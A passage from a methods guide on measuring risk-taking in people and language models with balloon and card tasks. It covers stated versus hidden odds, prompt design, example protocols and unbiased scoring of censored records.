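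The same evidence can lead to very different plans under the two assumptions. Suppose an agent has collected four balloons at 30 pumps each and burst a fifth on pump 15. If all burst points up to *N* are equally likely, the best fit to this record is *N* = 150, which implies a target of 75 pumps. If every pump carries the same risk of a burst, the best estimate of that risk is 1 in 135, and the best target is about 134 pumps.

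Researchers disagree about which of these beliefs people hold. Early modelling, including Pleskac's, suggested that players wrongly treat the risk as constant. Steiner reports that a later study asked players to rate the chance of a burst at different balloon sizes, and they expected the chance to rise steeply as the balloon grew.

People also know something about real balloons. In work with Renato Frey, Steiner inflated 100 of them with a bicycle pump until they burst. The burst points clustered around a typical value, whereas in the standard computer task they are spread evenly. For a balloon with a maximum of 64 pumps, the best target is 32 if the burst points are spread evenly, but 25 if they cluster around 32 with a standard deviation of 6. A player who reasonably expects this clustering in the standard task will therefore stop seven pumps early, even if they don't dislike risk.

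Steiner and Frey then ran two experiments, with 772 and 632 people, to test whether more realistic burst points would improve the task. Players formed more accurate beliefs about the best number of pumps, but the task did not become a better measure of individual differences in risk-taking. The unrealistic odds therefore can't be the task's only problem.

A language model's prior is even harder to guess. A benchmark of 64 would still be close to right if the model uses the maximum of 128 from its training data, even when its instructions omit that number.

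The experimenter can avoid most of this guesswork by stating the prior and hiding only the outcome. For example, the experimenter could tell the agent that a coin toss has decided whether all balloons of this colour have a maximum of 8 or 32 pumps, and that every burst point up to the maximum is equally likely. The agent still has to learn which maximum applies, but every history now has one correct belief and one best target to compare with the agent's choice. If the prior is left unstated, the experimenter should calculate the benchmark under several plausible priors and check whether the verdict on the agent changes.

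### Is stopping early a sign of risk aversion?

Economists often follow Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. De Groot and Thurik (2018), in *Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that the balloon task measures behaviour under uncertainty, despite its name. They classified 350 articles that used either the balloon task or a popular risk questionnaire, and judged that 88.3% ignored the distinction. The figure was still 78.3% when they gave debatable cases the benefit of the doubt.

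*Background uncertainty does not increase risk aversion in decision making* (2024) still used balloon choices to measure "risk preferences", although its players did not know that the maximum was 128.

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones. De Groot and Thurik describe the economist Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single belief about the unknown urn can explain both choices, since red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance. This dislike of unknown odds, called ambiguity aversion, gives an agent a reason to stop early that is separate from its prior and its risk attitude.

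An agent with this dislike might plan for the worst case. In the example with 8 or 32 pumps, a target of 4 averages at least 2 points whichever type the balloon is, while a target of 16 averages 8 points on the large type and nothing on the small one. The target of 16 has a clearly higher expected value if both types are equally likely, but 4 is the best target under the rule economists call maximin, which makes the worst case as good as possible. De Groot and Thurik point out that a regulator might reasonably use this rule when deciding about an untested chemical. Calling the target of 4 an error therefore assumes that the agent should average over its uncertainty.

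Some evidence suggests that the missing information lowers people's scores. De Groot describes a 2008 version in which players set their targets in advance, saw every burst point, and knew both the range and the best number of pumps. Women averaged 57.7 pumps and men 63.7. Averages in a step-by-step version with the same feedback and advice were lower than these but higher than in the original task. Information therefore seems to matter even when the format stays the same, although players who were told the best number may simply have been following advice.

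De Groot and Thurik also partly defend the task, arguing that a test with hidden odds may predict real behaviour better because people almost never know the exact odds in real life. They also accept that the line between risk and uncertainty is gradual, since players learn as they go. *Background uncertainty* has a further defence because it compared equally uninformed groups. A shared lack of information can't by itself create a difference between groups, though a treatment that affected learning could.

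These replies support using the balloon task to compare players or predict behaviour. They don't justify calling an agent risk-averse because it stopped before 64, since that compares the agent with someone who had information it never received. Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez (2005), in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task*, tried to separate the effects of learning from those of how players value gains by fitting both together.

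### When the history contradicts the odds

Telling players the odds solves the problem only if the stated odds are true. In most rounds of the original step-by-step card task, they were false because Figner's team had placed the loss cards last.

An attentive player could come to suspect that the shuffle isn't fair. Suppose a player turns over ten cards in each of ten rounds, five rounds with one loss card and five with three, and never finds a loss card. With a fair shuffle, the chance of this is about 1 in 2,260. A player who initially thought there was a 1% chance that loss cards always come last should now be 96% sure of it.

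The best stopping point depends heavily on which of the two beliefs the player holds. With one loss card, a gain of 30 and a loss of 750, the best target under the stated odds is six cards, and turning 31 would lose 262 points on average. But if the loss card always comes last, turning 31 cards earns 930 points every time. A player who turns over nearly the whole deck might therefore be reckless, or might have worked out how the game was built.

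The added rounds with an early loss show that the loss card doesn't always come last, but they don't rule out that it usually does. De Groot notes that it is hard to choose how many such rounds to add, because too few losses could encourage risk-taking. She says that rigged card tasks often don't match the loss rates of fair ones. Dijkstra and colleagues object to the deception itself. They also found that the result of one round affected behaviour in the next, even when loss cards were placed randomly and the previous round therefore gave no information about the next deck.

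In *Effects of Age and Initial Risk Perception on Balloon Analog Risk Task*, Koscielniak, Rydzewska and Sedek (2016) studied this influence with a rigged balloon game. They had 158 women play two series of 30 balloons, with a maximum of 30 pumps per balloon. The first three balloons burst on pumps 3, 4 and 1 in the unlucky series and on pumps 25, 27 and 28 in the lucky series. Players were more cautious after the unlucky start.

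That caution could be a sound response to misleading evidence. A player who thought that balloons held either 10 or 30 pumps, with equal probability, should be 96% sure of 10 after the three early bursts. The best target would then be 5 pumps instead of 15. Wichary, Pachur and colleagues (2017), in *Response*, reanalysed the data with a learning model and reached a similar interpretation. They estimated that the start affected players' beliefs about bursting more than their sensitivity to reward. Players were more sensitive to reward after the unlucky start, whereas a simple loss of appetite for risk should have made them less sensitive.

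In a rigged game, a researcher can calculate one benchmark from the true sequence, another from the stated odds, and a third from what a careful learner would believe after seeing the same outcomes as the agent. Only the third is fair to an agent that doesn't know about the rigging, and it must assume the learner starts with some probability that the experimenter's description is false.

Even the standard balloon task is not completely random. De Groot explains that the 2002 experimenters generated sets of burst points until they found one that averaged 64 overall and within every block of ten balloons. A late burst was therefore more likely than usual after several early ones. Expecting this is normally the gambler's fallacy, but here it would be correct. If an agent knew the rule, saw every burst point, and counted a total of 540 over the first nine balloons in a block, it would know that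 the tenth would burst on pump 100, so its best target would be 99 pumps.

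## Setting up the task for a language model

People play the balloon task on a screen, but a language model usually receives only a prompt, which is text from the experimenter. Changes to the prompt can shift the model's target stopping point even when the odds stay the same.

### Stated or hidden odds

If the prompt states the odds, the experimenter doesn't have to guess the model's prior, and the model has fewer things to get right. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six language models exam questions and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model should always have refused. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When a pure gamble with the same points replaced the questions, they refused 93% to 99%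 of the time. These were 2024 models, but newer ones may still have trouble when a task combines skills. With hidden odds, a model has to estimate the hazard as well as weigh it, and a mistake in either can change the stopping point it aims for.

Hiding the odds is useful for studying learning. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the instructions gave the rewards and the loss from a predator's attack, but the models had to learn the chance of an attack over 120 rounds. A researcher who borrows existing prompts should check whether they state the odds. *Centaur* (2024), a paper on a model of human cognition, includes text versions of the balloon and card tasks. Its card prompt gives the gain, the loss and the number of loss cards, while its balloon prompt gives no odds, only a warning that the balloon will explode at some point. A model's scores on the two tasks could therefore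 differ because of the missing odds.

An experimenter can also show a list of past outcomes instead of describing the odds. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared these two methods in 20 language models and 360 people. Each question offered two options, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. One version described the odds, and the other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The study used three pairs of options, each presented as gains and as losses. Varying the histories, the order of the options and the requests for an explanation produced 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

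Ge and colleagues compared the answers of models and people with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Across both versions, the correlation with this agent's answers was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people.

The researchers also estimated how consistently each model chose the option it seemed to value more, on a scale from almost 0 (random choice) to a cap of 1,000. The table gives the estimates for gains.

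| Model | Type | Odds described | Past outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Conversational | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 2.6 |

Ge and colleagues warn against reading these estimates too precisely, but the raw choices show the same split. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost the same way in both versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed somewhat more, and the conversational models' choices changed dramatically. Smaller reasoning models with downloadable weights also chose very differently between versions, so the format can still affect a model trained to reason.

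Some of the gap could come from the histories. One pair of options offered a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, so the expected payoffs differed by only 0.36. With 20 sampled outcomes per option, the worse option will look better nearly half the time. The fair benchmark is therefore the best choice given the outcomes the model saw.

These results favour stating the odds when measuring risk attitude, especially with conversational models. If the agent will learn from records of past outcomes in real use, the researcher should also test it with histories and report the two results separately. The histories in this study were ready-made lists. In a live balloon game, the model's own targets determine which outcomes it sees, so it also has to decide how much to explore.

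### Deciding in advance or step by step

The advance format avoids censoring and needs only one reply per balloon. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used it for both the card and balloon tasks because it matches how a language model commits to an answer.

One study measured the probability that the models gave to each possible number as an answer, instead of collecting written replies. This worked well on the card task, where valid numbers received 98% of the probability. On the balloon task they received only about 4%, because the models rarely replied with a bare number. The balloon scores therefore rest on a small share of what the models were likely to write. It is safer to let the model write a full reply and take the number from its last line.

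The step-by-step format is closer to how an agent works, but small errors accumulate. Suppose a model aims for 64 pumps but has a 2% chance of stopping by accident before each one. Even if no balloon ever burst, it would average only about 36 pumps, which is close to the usual human score. Random errors in this format look like caution because an accidental stop can remove dozens of pumps, while an accidental extra pump at the end usually adds only one.

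Repeated decisions can also make a model take more risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, play a slot machine with an average loss of 10% of each bet. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once, with a limit of $70, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round under the same limit. In both versions, it could stop playing after any round. A slot machine task differs from a balloon task, and some of the gap in bankruptcy rates may come from whether the model started playing at all, since it placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games in a related run with a fixed stake.

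Because of these problems, the advance format is the better main measure. Researchers who also want to know how the model acts as the task unfolds can add a separate step-by-step condition with the same stated odds.

### Showing earlier rounds

When the odds are stated, earlier rounds contain no useful information, so each balloon can have its own conversation. Dijkstra and colleagues found that a burst influenced children's next choice. Using separate conversations prevents this and keeps the rounds independent.

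If the odds of bursting are hidden, the model needs a record of each past balloon, showing the number of pumps, whether it burst and the points earned. The experimenter must also decide whether to reveal when collected balloons would have burst, because this changes the best policy. The experimenter can also edit the record to test learning.

The record should leave out comments. Lee and colleagues listed each bet, result and balance, then added in their example prompt that the player had lost four times in a row. The list already showed this, and pointing it out might encourage the model to react to the streak.

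The experimenter must also choose whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. A model that can see its earlier reasoning may repeat an old argument instead of looking at the new results, while one that can't has to work out its plan again from the record each time. Either choice is acceptable as long as it is the same for all models.

### Reasoning and code

A model that is allowed to reason before answering is less likely to make an arithmetic mistake, so an early stop is easier to interpret. If the model can also run code, it can calculate the value of every possible target almost instantly. The task then tests whether the model does the calculation and acts on the result. The main condition should give the model the same freedom to reason and run code that it will have in use.

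Ge and colleagues found that most models came closer to maximising expected payoff when they had to explain their choice in one sentence. They often came less close when asked for a mathematical explanation instead.

A researcher can also ask the model how risky it thinks the situation is. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the risk before choosing an action, so that they could compare actions at the same perceived risk. In the balloon task, the researcher can ask how likely the balloon is to burst at a given target. Answering could influence the target the model chooses, so some runs should leave the question out.

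Long replies can also cause scoring errors. In Lee and colleagues' investment game, many replies from two GPT models reached the length limit before giving a final decision, so the scoring program used the last option mentioned. Without a goal-setting instruction, these models appeared to choose the riskiest option in 36% and 45% of decisions, but the share was about 5% among replies with a proper final line. In the slot-machine game, the program counted unclear replies from one model as decisions to stop. In a balloon task, the same rule would count formatting errors as cautious choices.

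### Temperature and repeated runs

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, repeating a prompt gives nearly the same reply, so 100 repeats give little more information than one. Changing the wording provides better evidence. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 paraphrases of their gamble, and Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models unrelated roles, such as makeup artist or software developer.

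For an agent already in use, the natural choice is its normal temperature setting. The number of runs needed depends on how much the agent's answers vary, which differs greatly between models. Sun and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, with no memory carried over between trials. On average, the standard deviation of the risk ratings was 0.2% of their mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16% for Grok 4. In a drone-flying task, it was 52% for Qwen3-Max.

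A short pilot can show how many runs a model needs. If the model's targets have a standard deviation of 10 pumps, the average of 30 independent runs has a standard error of 1.8 pumps. Ge and colleagues used 10 runs per question at a temperature of 1 and found that increasing this to 50 made little difference. When the model sees its earlier results, the balloons in a session are not independent, so the sample size is the number of sessions.

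### The goal sentence

The instruction "Maximise your expected points" gives the model a precise objective. On a balloon with a maximum of 128 pumps, a model that chooses a target of 30 has failed to follow that objective, whatever the reason. The wording also hints at the method, which is to calculate an average.

Given the instruction "Earn points", a model could reasonably prefer a smaller but more reliable gain. It could also be guessing that the user would want this, so a low target isn't proof that the model itself dislikes risk.

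Many instructions fall between the two. Liu and colleagues asked their players to earn as many points as possible, which leaves unclear whether a high average is better than a small chance of a very high score. Lee and colleagues tested similar wording in their investment game, where every gamble lost money on average. The models went bankrupt in just under 19% of games with or without an instruction to maximise their reward, and in nearly 36% when told to set their own target. In the slot-machine game, the gap in bankruptcies between fixed and freely chosen bets narrowed when the models were explicitly told to maximise expected value, but not when they were told to maximise the final balance.

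The instruction "Earn points without popping the balloon" gives the model a second goal, avoiding bursts. The model might treat each burst as an extra loss of *c* points, on top of the points it actually loses. On a balloon with a maximum of *N* pumps and one point a pump, the average payoff for a target of *k* pumps is then *k*(*N* − *c* − *k*)/*N*, which is highest when *k* is (*N* − *c*)/2. If *N* is 128, the best target is 54 pumps when *c* is 20 and 30 pumps when *c* is 68. A model that took the instruction literally would not pump at all, because that is the only sure way to avoid a burst.

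### Recognising a published task

A model that recognises the balloon task may repeat the published best stopping point of 64 pumps. It could also repeat the human average of about 30, which would look like caution.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a similar problem with the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each tails. The expected payoff is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. The researchers asked 28 language models for their highest bid, 30 times each at a temperature of 0.7. The median bid was $10, which resembles what people bid.

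They then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21. This makes the game worse, so a cautious player should bid the same or less. Instead, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected value. The models may therefore have bid low in the original game because they were familiar with the usual answer. Or they may calculate the expected value when it is finite and make a modest guess when it isn't.

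An experimenter can make recall less useful by changing the published task:

- **A new cover story.** A game about a counter or a machine is harder to recognise than one about balloons. But a story can affect choices too. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that the kind of gain or loss in a scenario mattered to models' choices, and includes a purely mathematical version for comparison.
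- **An unusual maximum.** If the balloon holds 90 pumps, a model that repeats 64 will be wrong by 19.
- **Asymmetric payoffs.** A model may know the rule "choose half" without understanding why it works. If a burst on the 90-pump balloon costs 30 extra points, the best target falls from 45 to 30. If a burst instead pays a consolation prize of 30 points, the best target rises to 60. A model that always chooses 45 loses 2.5 points on average in both games.
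- **Neutral labels.** *Centaur* uses arbitrary letters for the two actions, and *CogBench* (2024) shuffles the letters that stand for its balloon types. The order of the options should vary as well, because conversational models in Ge and colleagues' study were sensitive to it.

The experimenter should also ask the model whether it recognises the task and which target has the highest expected score. These questions should be asked in separate conversations so that they can't influence the game. If the model calculates the best target correctly but chooses a much lower one in the game, poor arithmetic probably isn't the reason. If it names the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, its choices may partly reflect recall. Failing to name the task is weaker evidence that recall played no part, since a model can be influenced by a text without being able to identify it.

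### An example protocol

This protocol measures risk-taking with stated odds and the advance format. The main prompt uses an abstract game with the same mathematics as the balloon:

> You will play one round of a game. A counter starts at 0 and moves up one step at a time. Each step adds 1 point to your score for the round. A computer has picked one step from 1 to 90 as the fault step, with each step equally likely. If the counter reaches the fault step, the round ends and you lose all your points. If the counter stops before the fault step, you keep your points.
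>
> Choose how many steps the counter should take, from 0 to 90. Your aim is to earn points. You may reason before you answer. End your reply with "Steps:" followed by one whole number.

The experimenter runs this prompt with maximums of 44, 90 and 210 steps. The best targets are 22, 45 and 105 steps, with average scores of 11, 22.5 and 52.5 points. Using several maximums shows whether the model responds to the odds at all. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two models bet around 90% in a gambling task whether the odds were good or poor, while people bet more as the odds improved.

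For each maximum, the experimenter writes five versions of the prompt with the same meaning and runs each version 20 times at the agent's usual temperature. Every run is a new conversation with one round, for 300 rounds in total. Comparing the five versions shows how much the wording matters, and comparing runs of the same version shows how much the model varies by chance.

Each control condition changes one part of the 90-step game, except the balloon and hidden-odds conditions. All the control conditions have 100 rounds except the hidden-odds condition.

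| Change | Best target | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is to "maximise your expected points" | 45 | If the model chooses 45 here but less in the main game, it can find the best target but treats the open goal differently. |
| The aim is to "earn points without reaching the fault step" | Depends on the weight of the second goal | The drop from the main game shows how much weight the model gives to avoiding a fault. |
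| A fault costs 30 extra points | 30 | A model that stays at 45 may be using a "choose half" rule. |
| A fault pays a 30-point consolation prize | 60 | A model that stays at 45 may be using the same rule. |
| Ordinary balloon wording, with a stated maximum of 128 | 64 | A model that does well only here may be recalling the published answer. |
| The model decides after every step | 45 | A lower target could come from accidental stops or from a reaction to the growing score. |
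| The model may run code | 45 | If the model moves closer to 45, arithmetic was probably part of the problem. |
| The model must answer without reasoning | 45 | The change shows how much the result depends on reasoning. |
| The maximum is either 44 or 210, with equal probability, and stays the same for 10 rounds | 105 in the first round, then depends on the results so far | Later targets show whether the model learns from its results. |

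The hidden-odds condition has 40 sessions of 10 rounds, 20 with each of the two possible maximums. The prompt gives both maximums and lists the model's earlier choices and results, but it does not reveal the fault step after a successful stop. The first target should be 105, even though the maximum may be 44, because 105 has the highest average score in the first round and no other target would give the model more information about the maximum.

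The step-by-step condition requires the most replies from the model. With a target of 45 steps, a model will make about 34 decisions in an average round, so 100 rounds need roughly 3,400 replies instead of 100.

In separate conversations, the experimenter asks 20 times whether the model recognises the game and 20 times which target has the highest expected score. The limit on reply length should leave plenty of room for reasoning. If a reply has no valid final line, the experimenter counts it as missing, never as zero steps, and reports the number of missing replies in each condition.

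## Scoring the record without bias

In the step-by-step format, bursts leave gaps in the record of an agent's targets. Researchers usually handle these gaps with one of two averages, and both can badly misrepresent an agent.

### The adjusted mean

Researchers still commonly use the adjusted mean, which leaves out burst balloons. *The moderating role of legal emotions in the relationship between sensation seeking* (2025), a study of college students, used it to score 20 balloons with a maximum of 128 pumps. The usual reason for preferring it to a plain average, given in *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* (2023), is that bursts artificially restrict the range of pumping.

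The adjusted mean is biased downward only when an agent varies its target. An agent that always aims for 96 pumps collects only a quarter of its balloons, but each of those has 96 pumps, so its adjusted mean is 96.

Suppose an agent alternates between targets of 32 and 96, which average 64. Out of every 128 balloons with a target of 32, about 96 survive. Out of every 128 with a target of 96, about 32 survive. The adjusted mean is therefore

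(96 × 32 + 32 × 96)/(96 + 32) = 48.

The agent appears to stop 16 pumps early, although its average target is exactly 64. More generally, if an agent's targets have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, its adjusted mean over many balloons approaches

μ − σ²/(*N* − μ).

Erratic agents therefore look more cautious than steady ones with the same average target. If two agents both have an average target of 64, but one never varies and the other has a standard deviation of 20, the steady agent scores 64 and the erratic one scores about 58. Raising a language model's temperature could therefore lower its score without changing its average target.

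Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues (2008), in *Development of an Automatic Response Mode to Improve the Clinical Utility*, proved that the adjusted mean is biased. Coon and Lee (2021), in *A Bayesian Method for Measuring Risk Taking*, tested it against known levels of risk-taking and found that it came out too low. They also note that it can give quite different records the same score. For example, an agent that collects ten balloons at 40 pumps and bursts none scores 40. An agent that collects ten at 40 and bursts ten more on pumps between 70 and 90 also scores 40, although it was clearly aiming much higher on some balloons.

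Pooling several agents creates the same bias. If one agent always aims for 32 and another always aims for 96, the average of their separate adjusted means is 64. Pooling their collected balloons first gives 48, because the bolder agent contributes fewer of them.

### Attempted pumps

The other common score is the average number of attempted pumps on all balloons, counting the pump that causes a burst. An agent with a fixed target of *t* makes

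*t* − *t*(*t* − 1)/(2*N*)

pumps on average. The part after the minus sign is the average number of pumps that early bursts prevent.

| Agent | Average target | Adjusted mean | Attempted pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aims for 32 | 32 | 32 | 28.1 |
| Always aims for 64 | 64 | 64 | 48.25 |
| Always aims for 96 | 96 | 96 | 60.4 |
| Alternates between 32 and 96 | 64 | 48 | 44.25 |
| Never stops | 128 | None | 64.5 |

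If a researcher compares an agent's average number of attempted pumps with the best stopping point of 64, the best possible agent looks 16 pumps too cautious. An agent that never stops looks almost perfect, although it bursts every balloon and earns nothing.

Comparing attempted pumps with 48.25 would be fairer, but only for agents with a fixed target. The agent that alternates between targets of 32 and 96 would still look like one that always aims for about 56. De Groot notes that both scores are biased downwards, though the adjusted mean is generally less biased.

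### Recovering the hidden targets

A burst on pump 50 shows only that the agent's target was at least 50. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, since they know only the minimum time those patients will survive. Their methods work here if the researcher treats the agent's decision to stop as the event being timed, and a burst as an interruption that hides when the agent would have stopped.

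For balloons with the same odds, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each number of pumps *k*, starting from zero, count the balloons that were still intact after *k* pumps, so that the agent had to choose whether to stop or continue.
2. Count how many of those balloons the agent collected at *k*. Dividing this by the first count gives the stopping chance at *k*.
3. Multiply together the chances of not stopping at each number from zero to *k*. The result is the estimated share of targets above *k*.
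4. Multiply the share of targets above *k* − 1 by the stopping chance at *k* to get the share of targets equal to *k*. At zero, the share is just the stopping chance.

The average target is the sum of each possible target multiplied by its share.

The agent that alternates between targets of 32 and 96 pumps provides a check. Suppose it plays 128 balloons with each target, one for each burst point from 1 to 128. Its stopping chance is zero except at 32 and 96 pumps.

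| Pumps made | Balloons still intact | Collected here | Stopping chance | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 192 | 96 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 96 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0.5 |

The estimated average is 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 96 = 64, which is correct. The method also shows that the agent never aimed for 64.

The method works because the balloons still intact at 32 pumps are a fair sample of all the balloons. Up to that point, balloons with either target were equally likely to burst. This requires the burst point to be unrelated to the target, which is guaranteed if the burst point is drawn at random and the agent can't predict it. Mixing balloons with maximums of 32 and 128 pumps would break this condition if the agent set lower targets for the smaller balloons, because those also burst sooner.

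A researcher who knows the odds can take a shortcut and weight each collected balloon by the inverse of its chance of surviving. A balloon collected at *c* pumps had a (128 − *c*)/128 chance of lasting that long, so it counts as 128/(128 − *c*) balloons. Each balloon collected at 32 pumps counts as 1⅓, and each one collected at 96 counts as four. This also gives an average of 64 for the alternating agent. Because the weight at 96 is so large, any estimate of high targets depends heavily on the few balloons that happen to survive.

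A researcher can also include other influences on stopping, such as a burst on the previous balloon. *Survival modeling*, a programming guide, treats the problem as ordinary regression on carefully arranged data, which for a balloon game would have one row per decision, marked "stopped" or "continued". *Fitting Basic Discrete-Time Hazard Models*, a textbook chapter, adds that the researcher must understand the model's assumptions and check how well it fits. The "hazard" in these texts would be the agent's chance of stopping, not the balloon's chance of bursting.

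Software can interrupt a round too. If a program cuts off every conversation after 50 decisions, an agent that was still pumping had a target of at least 50. Recording the cutoff as a choice to stop at 50 would make the agent look more cautious than it is.

### Asking in advance or using a model

The advance format, in which the player states a target before starting, removes the need for these corrections. Pleskac and colleagues found that it gave unbiased averages and still predicted people's substance use. The average should include every stated target, even those on balloons that burst. Kocielnik and colleagues asked language models for a target in advance, but described risk-taking in the balloon task as the average on unburst balloons. Leaving out the burst balloons would bring back the bias.

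The advance format can also change behaviour. Young and McCoy (2018), in *Variations on the balloon analogue risk task*, tested a related change with 54 students. The balloon inflated by itself, and players pressed a key to collect. One group saw a burst balloon disappear immediately, while the other saw every balloon grow to full size and learned only afterwards whether they had stopped in time. The second group let the balloons grow about 27% larger on average, although the two groups behaved much alike by the end.

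De Groot cites a study of the bomb task in which delaying the explosion made no difference. A target stated in advance is therefore good evidence of what an agent plans, but the agent may stop at a different point in a live game.

With language models, researchers have another way to recover hidden targets. If a balloon bursts on pump 40, the researcher can copy the conversation up to that point, tell the model in the copy that the balloon survived, and let it continue. This shows where the model would have stopped in that run. The copies should not feed into later rounds, because their outcomes would give the model a false picture of the odds.

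Censored regression is useful when the researcher has only a step-by-step record and wants to compare several conditions. It assumes that targets follow a particular curve, such as a bell curve. A collected balloon contributes the probability of that exact target, while a burst contributes the probability that the target was at least the number of pumps at which the balloon burst. The regression then finds the curve that makes the whole record most likely.

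Young and McCoy used this method in another experiment, where 114 students each played 250 balloons. The method gave an average stopping size of about 845 units, with one pump equal to 100 units. Leaving out burst balloons lowered the estimate by 146 units, or about one and a half pumps, and made people look more alike than they were. Even after the correction, players stopped too early on the balloons least likely to burst, so the bias did not explain all of their apparent caution.

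Güney, Kapadia and colleagues also used censored regression to analyse a fishing game. Coon and Lee (2021) developed a version that estimates each player's consistency as well as their willingness to take risks, and they provide free code.

These methods depend on the assumed curve. If a researcher assumes that an agent is equally likely to stop after every pump, the best estimate of its average target is the total number of pumps divided by the number of collected balloons. An agent that always aims for 64 makes an average of 48.25 pumps per balloon and collects half of the balloons, so the estimate is 48.25/0.5 = 96.5. This estimate accounts for bursts, but because the assumed curve is wrong, an agent that plays perfectly appears reckless. With plenty of balloons, the step-by-step count of stopping chances is safer because it assumes no curve.

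### The censored mixture model for the card task

Censoring was especially severe in the card game that Dijkstra and colleagues analysed, because most of the children's rounds ended on a loss card. Their censored mixture model treats those rounds as censored regression does, and adds two features.

First, the model allows for favourite numbers. Many children stopped at 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 cards, probably because these numbers complete rows or columns on the screen. Others stopped at 10, turned over no cards, or went on to 31. A smooth curve would miss these peaks, so the model gives these numbers extra probability. A language model's stopping points might have similar peaks at round numbers or at 64.

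Second, the model assumes that the children belong to several hidden groups that differ in their willingness to take risks. The chosen version has four. The table compares the average number of cards the children turned over with the model's estimate of how many a typical child in each group intended to turn over.

| Share of children | Cards turned over | Cards intended (estimate) | Rounds ended by a loss card, out of 16 |
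|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 28% | 7.7 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 36% | 10.0 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| 27% | 11.7 | 37.5 | 14.3 |

By raw count, the boldest group turned over just over twice as many cards as the most cautious group, but the estimates suggest that it intended to turn over more than six times as many. The estimate for the boldest group was 37.5 cards, which is impossible in a deck of 32. The curve used for the estimates has no upper limit, and this group hit a loss card in almost 90% of its rounds, so there was little direct evidence of where it would have stopped.

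The estimate also depends on the number of groups. It is 30.9 cards with three and 46.8 with six. The usual statistical test kept favouring more groups, so Dijkstra and colleagues chose four, partly by requiring that each group be reasonably large and distinct. The children in the last group clearly meant to turn over many more than 11.7 cards, but we can't tell from the record how many more.

The model suits large groups of players with different habits. For a single agent with stated odds, asking for its target in advance is simpler and more reliable.

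### Signed deviation and regret

Once the researcher has a distribution of targets, they can compare it with the optimum using signed deviation and regret. The signed deviation is the average target minus the best target, so a negative value means stopping early. Regret is the expected number of points lost by not choosing the best target, which is (*t* − 64)²/128 for a target of *t* on the 128-pump balloon.

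Because inconsistency adds to regret, the researcher should calculate the regret for each target and then average the results. The agent that alternates between 32 and 96 has an average signed deviation of zero but an average regret of 8 points. Actual earnings are too noisy to replace this calculation.

Young and McCoy quote results from the original 2002 experiment that show how the two measures differ. The table treats each human average as if it were a fixed target.

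| Maximum pumps | Best target | Human average | Signed deviation | Regret in points | Regret as a share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 28 | −36 | 10.1 | 32% |
| 32 | 16 | 11 | −5 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 8 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.03 | 1.6% |

Signed deviation is the right measure of whether an agent is cautious or reckless. Regret is a better measure of how many points its choices lose, since a sizeable deviation near the optimum may lose almost none. Expressing regret as a share of the best average makes games of different sizes easier to compare. But this share is undefined in the four settings of the card task where the best choice is to turn over no cards, because the best average is zero. In those settings, the researcher should report regret in points.

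The researcher should also report results separately for each setting. In Dijkstra and colleagues' card task, changing from one loss card to three lowers the best number of cards to turn over from 8.75 to 1, averaged over the four combinations of gain and loss, but the children intended to turn over only 1.7 fewer. Raising the gain from 10 to 30 points raises the best number from 1.5 to 8.25 on average, but the children intended to turn over slightly fewer cards at the higher gain. A single average deviation from the best number would show that the children took too many cards, but not how little they responded to the odds and payoffs.

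### Agents at the extremes

An agent that never stops has no adjusted mean, because it never collects a balloon. Young and McCoy dropped one participant who had collected only once. Removing such players can make a group look more cautious by excluding its boldest members, so researchers should report how many they removed.

If an agent never stops during the test, its record shows only that its target is at least the highest pump on which a balloon burst. After 30 balloons, this minimum averages about 124. If the agent really would never stop, its signed deviation is +64 and its regret is the full 32 points.

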